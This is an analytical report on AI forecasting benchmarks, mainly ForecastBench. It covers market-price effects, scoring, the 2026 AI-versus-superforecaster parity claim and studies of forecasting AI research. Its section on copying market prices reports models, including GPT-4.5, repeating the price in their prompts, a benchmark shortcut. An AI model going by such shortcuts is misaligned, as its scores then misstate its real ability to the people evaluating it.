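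## ForecastBench: what a market price in the prompt is worth

For ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute runs some models on the same live questions with and without the current prediction market price, a comparison the Metaculus tournaments lack. The results show how much of a score can come from the price alone. They also matter for interpreting the institute's finding that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters.

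### How a round works

Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A program writes the other half, called dataset questions, by filling in templates with public data on conflicts, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia records. One example, from Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular world record in a month. A market question requires one forecast, while a dataset question can require up to eight, for different dates.

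The program selects the questions ten days before the forecasts are due and records each market's price then. Teams receive the questions at the start of the due date and have 24 hours to submit, according to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. The recorded price in a prompt is therefore about ten days old, though a system with internet access can look up the current one.

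The institute publishes three leaderboards:

- The Baseline board covers models without tools, fine-tuning or market prices.
- The Tournament board accepts any method, including search. The institute gives its own entries the recorded price. Outside teams can use it too, and do not have to publish their prompts.
- The preliminary board ranks new systems on dataset questions alone, usually after about ten days.

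### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The institute now reports results on a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to every event that happens and 30% to every event that doesn't scores 70, so the index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Because of the square root, the same reduction in Brier score adds more points near the top of the scale. Lowering the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4.

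Kučinskas and colleagues originally described the index as strictly proper, meaning that honest probabilities always earn the best expected score. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that this was a mistake after a reader questioned it. On a single question, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58 if they forecast 70%, but 70 if they forecast 100%. The institute says the mistake does not change its rankings. It averages the Brier scores over many questions before taking the square root, so a ranking on either type of question matches the ranking by average Brier score.

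Superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and today's systems answer different ones. To compare them, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − difficulty

On the Tournament board, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market's price on the due date. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a Brier score of 0.01 and an adjusted score of 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market.

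Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. A question counts as hard if forecasters did worse on it than their other results suggest. The institute then adds the average difficulty back to the adjusted score and converts the total to the Brier Index.

Outdated knowledge could distort these estimates. A model without search tends to get worse as its training data age, which would make later questions look harder than they are and give newer systems too much credit compared with the superforecasters of 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff. Some distortion may remain, since a model can lose accuracy within that first year. The rule doesn't affect market questions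 on the Tournament board, because their difficulty comes from the price.

### News articles in the first round

Karger and colleagues tested news and market prices in July 2024. They used the retrieval system that Halawi and colleagues built, which had improved Brier scores by 0.02 in a backtest. The table shows the scores of two models on 76 market questions (lower is better). All four versions used the same prompt, which asked the model to reason in writing first.

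| Model | Neither | News only | Price only | News and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| GPT-4o | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.105 |

Superforecasters scored 0.074 on these questions, and members of the public scored 0.089. News by itself did not improve either model's score, though 76 questions are too few to rule out a gain of 0.02.

On the full set of 1,000 questions, three models that already had the market price scored worse when they were also given news. Claude's overall score worsened from 0.123 to 0.143, a statistically significant change. GPT-4o's went from 0.128 to 0.137 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.134 to 0.139. Half of the questions in this set combined two events, which made them harder to research.

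One possible reason news did not help is that articles rarely cover things like the temperature at a French weather station, the subject of one dataset question. Another is that Claude's training data ended only about three months before the forecasts, so it was missing little recent information. But GPT-4o's ended about nine months before, and news alone did not improve its forecasts either.

The scoring also made news look less useful. If a market was still open, Karger and colleagues scored a forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. A model that knew the price lost points whenever an article moved its forecast away from the crowd's, even if the article was right. For the same reason, the table probably overstates how much knowing the price improves accuracy.

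### The same models with and without the price

Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, avoided this problem by using only resolved questions from the benchmark's public data. The data include 30 runs in which the institute's own models answered the same questions with and without the recorded price, giving 2,916 matched pairs. The price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 index points.

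The next table compares the median scores with reference points on market questions. The Brier scores in the last column are calculated with the formula above.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| Institute's models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Recorded price, copied unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |
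| Price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi, the leading AI system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the price, the models did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. Half of the markets had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so many of the questions were not hard for anyone following events. But the institute's models had no access to news, so they often couldn't tell which questions were nearly settled. Their low score therefore reflects missing information more than poor reasoning.

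A market price gives a model traders' judgement as well as information, because traders have already read and weighed the news. This helps to explain why the price improved Brier scores by about 0.13 in ForecastBench, while search results without prices improved them by 0.035 to 0.082 in ForecastGym. The two tests used different models and questions, so the comparison is only rough.

Once they had the price, the models made it worse. They would have scored almost three points higher by submitting it unchanged. Changing a price helps only if the new forecast is closer to the true chance. Moving from 80% to 90%, for example, improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 85%. If a forecaster's changes have nothing to do with the market's errors, the average cost is the square of the typical change:

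expected increase in Brier score = (typical change)²

Random changes of 13 percentage points to the market price would produce the same deficit as the models', about 0.017. A model whose knowledge is a year old has little reason to think it knows something the traders don't, so it should usually leave the price alone. The result does not show how well the same models would adjust a price after reading the latest news.

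### Checking the figures against the institute's own

The institute's pages confirm this analysis's formula for the index and its description of the two kinds of prompt. Dominus's figures also reproduce the published market score for superforecasters. The superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, and adding the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which converts to 75.6.

None of these pages reports the paired comparison. The closest check is the 2024 paper, where the market price also helped, but by much less. Claude's gain in the earlier table equals about four index points, and GPT-4o's about two. GPT-4 Turbo gained about six when it answered without written reasoning.

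Some of this difference arises because open questions in 2024 were scored against the crowd forecast. A forecast of 60% is close to a crowd forecast of 50% but far from either possible outcome, so models without the price looked better than they would have on resolved questions. The 2024 figures also come from some of the strongest models of the time, while Dominus reports the median run. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the 16-point figure depends on one pseudonymous analysis, for which Dominus has published the code.

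The institute's separate estimates of progress are consistent with this. Bastani and colleagues found that leading models improved on market questions by 0.015 Brier points a year with the market price in the prompt and by 0.036 without it. A strong starting forecast improves weak models' scores most, which hides much of the difference between them and stronger models.

### Copying the price and beating it

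Some models do little more than repeat the market price they are given. Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that forecasts from GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. They noted that a model taking this shortcut could do better by looking up the current price.

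Dominus looked for the same pattern across the benchmark. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine had a correlation above 0.99. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. This does not prove copying, because an independent forecaster will often say 1% when the market is at 1%.

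Dominus then tested 527 entries using adjusted scores, which compare each entry with the market price on the due date. It reports that 442 did significantly worse than the price, while none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this, slightly inaccurately, as a comparison with the price the entries had been shown. The due-date price is more recent and scores about 0.008 better, so even an exact copy of the shown price would tend to score worse than it.

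Dominus also compares the entries with the recorded price, which is the fairer comparison. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a copy of that price. This count does not allow for chance, but it still suggests that most entries do not improve on the price.

Two forecasters beat the due-date price by enough to be significant on their own, before any correction:

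| Forecaster | Adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's May 2026 system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument works for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard. The top entry among hundreds is likely to have had some luck.

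Still, Cassi's result is good evidence that the system does more than copy market prices, since a perfect copy of the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero. The institute describes Cassi as a program that breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Cassi may well use market prices in this process, as the superforecasters did. Dominus quotes one who wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right".

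### The July 2026 parity finding

The institute based its announcement on the Tournament board, which gives market and dataset questions equal weight. It tested whether each leading system differed in accuracy from the median superforecaster:

| Developer | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.41 means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. None of the differences was significant, but that doesn't prove the forecasters are equally accurate. The superforecasters' market score comes from only 57 resolved questions, and those questions make up half of their overall score. With so few questions, a real difference of 0.01 could easily go undetected.

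Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, as did an anonymous entry. The institute said no AI system had done this before. It considers these questions a better test of human-like skill because many of them concern unusual events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened. But Cassi's lead over the superforecasters in adjusted score is less than 0.005, far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

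AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, led by three from the company Torchcast. Rankings on that board can change quickly. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but three had dropped below them by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

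Changes in the published index are also misleading. On market questions, superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 in April, but by August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts. Their index fell because the average difficulty of the questions had risen by 37%, and the institute adds that average to everyone's score.

When the adjusted scores are converted back, the best AI score in April was about 0.002 worse than the due-date price, while Cassi's in August was 0.022 better. The best AI forecasts had gone from roughly matching the market to beating it.

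Besides noting the age of the human forecasts, the institute warned that scores may shift as more questions resolve and that the overlapping confidence intervals suggest parity more than superiority. Later accounts have been less careful. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), for example, cites the announcement as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions.

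### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, published a reply, *Not So Fast*, eight days after the announcement. The company has a commercial interest, since clients have less reason to pay for human forecasts if software is as good. *Not So Fast* objects to the old human baseline, the way the superforecasters worked, the choice of questions and the copying of prices.

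The company's main complaint is that the institute compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. On market questions, the superforecasters' score measures how far they beat 2024 prices, and Cassi's how far it beat more recent ones. The comparison is therefore fair, despite the age of the human forecasts, if markets were equally hard to beat in both periods.

Dominus tested part of this assumption. Forecasters tend to do better against the market when its price is close to 50%, so a different mix of prices could have favoured one side. Correcting for the mix changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The correction can't show whether traders have become more or less accurate since 2024, or superforecasters have improved, perhaps by using AI.

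The comparison on dataset questions is weaker because there is no market price to use as a common reference. It depends instead on a chain of models that answered overlapping sets of questions, and errors can build up along the chain. Good Judgment adds that developers can now study the templates and data sources, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024.

Karger and colleagues asked 39 superforecasters to answer at least 20 questions each over nine days. About halfway through, the participants could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them and revise their own. Good Judgment is therefore only partly right when it also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates.

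The company says that its smallest normal projects use at least 16 superforecasters per question, who can keep updating their forecasts as news arrives. That process would probably be more accurate than the one in the study. But the benchmark uses the group's median, which is usually more accurate than one person's forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its 2025 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that comparing a single model with a group's median was unfair to the model. That objection is weaker for Cassi, which combines several models.

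Good Judgment argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are effectively dataset questions. The company's clients more often ask about new political situations with little data. This limits how far the finding applies, as does the restriction to yes-or-no questions. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The experts he consulted thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on these.

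On copying, Good Judgment cites GPT-4.5's correlation of 0.994, which the institute itself had published nine months earlier with a warning that copying reveals little about a model's ability. That figure is for an older model than the systems in the July announcement. Good Judgment also says the announcement did not address copying, and it was right that nobody had examined whether the newer systems were doing it. Dominus's analysis in August partly filled that gap, and its result for Cassi is evidence against simple copying.

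Good Judgment's other evidence is a Financial Times backtest on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system matched the market, and for one meeting it wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. That difference improves the Brier score on one question by less than 0.01, and the central bank makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test is too small to settle the dispute.

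The reply also mentions that Metaculus's Pros had beaten bots "by a large margin", but Wilson found that this lead had almost vanished by the summer 2026 season.

The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, and to add updated dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. New human forecasts would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024. Good Judgment wants the round to include teamwork and continuing updates, and warns that repeating the 2024 design would only produce a more recent baseline. The institute does not appear to have published any results from the round by early December. Alexander, who had recently spoken with people at the institute, was still citing the July announcement on 19 November.

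## The record on questions about AI progress

Superforecasters provide the human standard on ForecastBench, but their record on AI progress is weak. The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and domain experts between June and October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

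Four of these questions concerned AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

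| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. A forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

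The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their mistake about AI therefore did not reflect a general caution about new technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither individual forecasters nor the group's median forecast did better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

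Extending the trend has also worked fairly well for AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale, on which the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year. A trend forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so a change in how developers train models may explain the underestimate.

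The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's median forecasts of AI research ability are still low, but its members disagree widely. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expect AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by 2030.

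### Projected dates for matching top forecasters

AI forecasting ability is a good test case because the institute and Metaculus both projected when AI would match top human forecasters. The table compares their dates with the situation in mid-2026.

| Projection made | What it covers | Projected date | 95% interval | Situation in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ForecastBench, all questions | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | No significant difference in July |
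| October 2025 | Dataset questions only | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 | AI level in May |
| October 2025 | Market questions only | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 | One named system ahead in July |
| January 2026 | ForecastBench, all questions | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 | As above |
| Between January and July 2026 | All questions, by Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 | As above |
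| Between January and July 2026 | All questions, by Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 | As above |
| By May 2026 | Metaculus, bots with one simple prompt | Around June 2027 | None given | No direct test |

The October projections come from Bastani and colleagues, and the two for 2027 come from Kučinskas and colleagues. In January the Forecasting Research Institute also moved its date for market questions to August 2026, which is much closer to the result.

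The projected dates for all questions look four to ten months late, which overstates the error. The institute had projected when the best AI system would equal the superforecasters' score, but in July it announced only that it could no longer reliably tell the two apart, which is easier to achieve. Superforecasters still ranked first in the table it published that month, which de Neufville reproduces. The projection of November 2026 for an equal score may therefore have been about right.

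Metaculus's projection is for bots with a simple prompt. The best of these trailed the Pros by about 16 peer points, a gap that would take about 18 months to close if it narrowed by 0.9 points a month. The team that drew level with the Pros in summer 2026 combined the ten best bots in a tournament open to any harness, so its result does not show when a bot with a simple prompt will catch up.

Straight-line extrapolation still had several weaknesses. The institute moved its projected date for all questions from November 2026 to March 2027, only months before it announced parity. It had fitted the line to few leading models over about two years, so a few new results could shift the date considerably.

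The projected date also depended on the scale. Kučinskas and colleagues got March 2027 using the Brier score and May 2027 using the Brier Index, and had no strong evidence for preferring either. The dates differ because the Brier Index uses a square root, so progress that is linear on one scale is curved on the other.

Extrapolating from a trend in models also could not predict improvements in harnesses. The institute warned in October 2025 that its runs, which used basic prompts and no news, probably understated what AI could do. Cassi's system later improved by nearly 0.01 Brier points from one extra step, in which a model reviews any forecast that differs greatly from the market price. At the institute's estimated rate of 0.016 points a year, that improvement equaled about seven months of progress.

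In October, the projected dates for matching superforecasters on dataset questions and on market questions were both earlier than the date for all questions combined. The overall date was later because different models led on each type, OpenAI's o3 on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions. Matching superforecasters overall requires a single system that does well on both.

All four intervals for the full set of questions included July 2026, but each was about two years wide. They also accounted only for uncertainty in fitting the line, not for the possibility that progress would speed up or slow down.

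Even so, the lines did better than most people's judgement. Bastani and colleagues mention a podcast in which the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In LEAP's February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. None of those dates has arrived, but all three look too late given the July results.

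Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of these superforecasters did not think an early win for AI would mean much. Some pointed out that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the mark by luck. Another instead expected progress to slow, writing that "the last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard". So far there is little sign of such a slowdown on this benchmark.

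### Automated forecasts of AI advances

There is little direct evidence on how well automated systems forecast AI progress. Metaculus reports bots' scores by question type, but there seems to be no published score for its questions about AI. Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch do not appear to have published scored sets of resolved forecasts on AI progress either. The best test would be to give models the LEAP panel's questions and score both the models and the panel.

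The result on a single question can be misleading. For example, Metaculus's bots beat the better-informed Pros on the question about bots in the Quarterly Cup. The earlier results by subject, in which search often made technology forecasts worse, are based on few questions and cover much more than AI.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which covers scientific advances in general. Its 17,429 questions are based on 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. About a quarter of the advances come from AI research, and the set also includes leaderboard results on AI benchmarks. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

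The models did little better than guessing at whether a described result would happen. GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time on events from after its training cutoff, and average accuracy was close to 50% in every field, including AI. Wu and colleagues note that always answering No would have scored 57%, which is the share of questions that describe altered, false versions of real results. This comparison is unfair to the models, because their reported accuracy is the average of their scores on the true and altered versions. Always answering No should score 50% on that measure.

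Models were better at dating advances in AI than in most other sciences. The score for a date is

date score = *e*^(−0.1 × error in months)

so an exact answer scores 1. The average was 0.481 for AI, which corresponds to a constant error of about seven months, compared with 0.272 for biology and 0.198 for chemistry.

All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of four months for Llama 3.3 and 26 months for GPT-4o. The set contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, which weakens this as evidence that the forecasts are too cautious. If a model predicts 2027 for ten advances, and half arrive before 2027 and half after, only the early ones can be in the set. The model's dates will then look too late even though they were right on average.

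Wu and colleagues also asked models about benchmark results that nobody had achieved yet. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate computers, was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, and every model had predicted that reaching 83% would take longer. This is only one question, and questions that resolve within a month are more likely than most to have surprised forecasters.

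Search limited to earlier pages improved timing forecasts only a little. On a sample of events from after GPT-5.4's cutoff, it raised the model's date score by 0.07, while unrestricted search raised it by a further 0.44. Wu and colleagues call the 0.44 gain a forecasting gap, but unrestricted search can find the published result. The figure therefore measures how much a model gains from seeing the answer, and no real forecaster could close the whole gap.

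People did better than GPT-4o when both had the same evidence on 100 AI advances:

| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a result would happen | 73.0% correct | 52.5% correct |
| Which approach would achieve it | 67.0% correct | 40.0% correct |
| When it would happen | 0.65 date score | 0.54 date score |

The participants answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, but they may still have half-remembered some outcomes. GPT-4o is an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence about current systems.

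Forecasts about AI also require knowing how good today's systems are. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports that when language models compare two named systems on a benchmark, they pick the stronger one 77% to 80% of the time. They do worse with newer systems, but this may be because those systems are harder to rank rather than because of a training cutoff. A simple statistical method based on features of the systems' names loses about as much accuracy on them.

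### Predicting which research ideas will work

Researchers have better data on a narrower kind of forecast, predictions of how AI experiments will turn out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about which of two ideas from the same paper would work better, such as which of two methods for getting past a model's safety training would succeed more often. Each question describes both ideas without their results and names at least three benchmarks. The correct answer is the idea that performed better on more of them.

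The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined it with an agent that searches for related papers. They compared this system with 25 specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Five specialists judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with retrieval, not fine-tuned | 1,585 | 51.9% |
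| Full system | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Full system, NLP pairs | 45 | 64.4% |
| Majority of five experts, same pairs | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, same pairs | 45 | 60.0% |
| Full system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

On the 45 NLP pairs, the system got 29 right and the experts' majority vote got 22. The best experts got 27, though Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. The sample is too small to show that the system is better than a good specialist.

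Wen and colleagues asked models about each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, and one that guessed but stuck to its answer would score 50%. They describe models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, but GPT-4.1's score of 51.9% may reflect some real knowledge that changing the order of the ideas often disrupted.

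How much retrieval helped depended on how much of each paper the model could use. On 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without retrieval, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers. Abstracts made it favour older ideas, and they often leave out the detailed comparisons that would help with such a forecast.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 raised its accuracy by about 25 points, while the same training raised GPT-3.5's only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that both weaker reasoning and a September 2021 training cutoff held GPT-3.5 back, but the comparison cannot separate their effects.

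To prevent leakage, the researchers included in every test pair at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the date they give as GPT-4.1's training cutoff. They also limited the agent to retrieving papers from before that date. Later revisions of those papers could still have leaked some information.

A model could also do well by favouring the newer idea, since papers usually report that their new method wins. Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest 289 other shortcuts, such as favouring more specialised ideas. The system averaged 81.3% on pairs where a shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% where it did not, so shortcuts may account for some of its accuracy but not all.

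The unpublished ideas are the best check on leakage, since neither they nor their results had appeared online. The system got 21 of 33 right, which could easily be luck. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, but Wen and colleagues do not say how often the new idea won, so we can't tell how well a forecaster would have done by always choosing the existing method.

Later work suggests that small models can learn the same skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. Their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But their training and test sets covered the same years, and the models may have read about many of the test papers during pretraining. They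 report that the skill carried over to 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later, and to Wen and colleagues' test set.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, avoided published results by running new experiments. Three models proposed changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, with instructions to improve the score in half the cases and worsen it in the other half. The researchers ran the changes and had five models predict each new score from the code and a description of the change. This gave 269 usable results:

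| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Direction correct | Average real change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.6 |

About 43% of the changes improved the score, so a forecaster who always predicted a worse result would have been right at most 57% of the time. All five models did better. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best available idea.

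Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. When the real change was 2 units, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information will underestimate the changes that turn out to be extreme. Users of the forecasts need to know how large the real change is likely to be for a given prediction. The last column of the table gives an estimate of this, calculated as R² divided by the slope of the researchers' fitted line. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8, which means that real changes were on average about 0.8 times as large as predicted, so its predictions were slightly too large.

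The models could not have seen the results of these experiments in training, but all eight tasks are old public competitions, so the models may have remembered which methods had worked well in them. Bansal and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Zijun Wang and colleagues, which found that giving models records of past experiments improved such predictions. Each run in Bansal and colleagues' own test had to finish within 15 minutes, so the results may not apply to training large language models, where choosing the wrong experiment costs far more.

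## Longer-range automated forecasts of AI progress

Researchers can check a prediction about a small experiment within minutes, but they must wait until 2030 to check a forecast of how capable AI will be that year. Anyone who uses such a forecast before then has to judge whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

### Cheap forecasts in large numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute and Wilson reported in 2026 that AI systems nearly matched top human forecasters on short-range questions, which is the main reason for optimism about longer-range automated forecasts.

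AI forecasts are also fast and cheap. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The three answers are similar, though they could all be wrong. Simpler questions cost less. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the 15 highest-placed prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question.

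At such prices, researchers can ask about the same outcome over many periods and under many assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard that does this for catastrophes. It uses the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Each model does its own web research, and the forecasts update weekly, according to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

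The table shows the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people. The experts are members of the LEAP panel, who answered a similar question in May and June 2026.

| Period | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

### From months to years

Nearly all the evidence that AI can forecast well comes from questions that resolve within a few months. For the dataset questions in Murphy's backtest, only the outcomes at 7, 30 and 90 days were known in time to score. No study from 2026 seems to have measured how quickly the accuracy of AI forecasters falls as the forecast horizon extends to several years.

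There are reasons to expect accuracy to fall substantially on longer-range questions. Forecasters often do well on short-range questions by assuming that little will change, but that would be a poor starting point for forecasting AI over five years. Short-range questions also often have a market price to start from, and most of the ForecastBench entries that Dominus analysed failed to improve on that price. Few questions about AI in 2035 have a well-traded market.

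A wrong assumption about the pace of progress also causes larger errors in longer-range forecasts. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the best models will keep gaining 0.55 units a year on the common capability scale described earlier, but the real pace is 0.75. The forecast is off by 0.05 units after three months, which hardly matters. After three years it is off by 0.6 units, more than a year's progress at the assumed pace.

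Doubts about long-range forecasting predate AI forecasters. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argued that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Specialists can also revise their forecasts quickly. Three months after the AI Futures Project published a model of AI timelines, one of its forecasters had moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Such a large revision shows how uncertain the first date was, though it isn't necessarily a mistake.

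Alexander calls AI an anomaly in forecasting. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. Some experts Alexander consulted don't see a problem with forecasts about AI, and events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen.

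But some things are easier to predict over years than over months. A delayed test may change when a single model is released, but such chance events partly cancel out over a longer period. Extrapolating simple trends has predicted AI capabilities fairly well.

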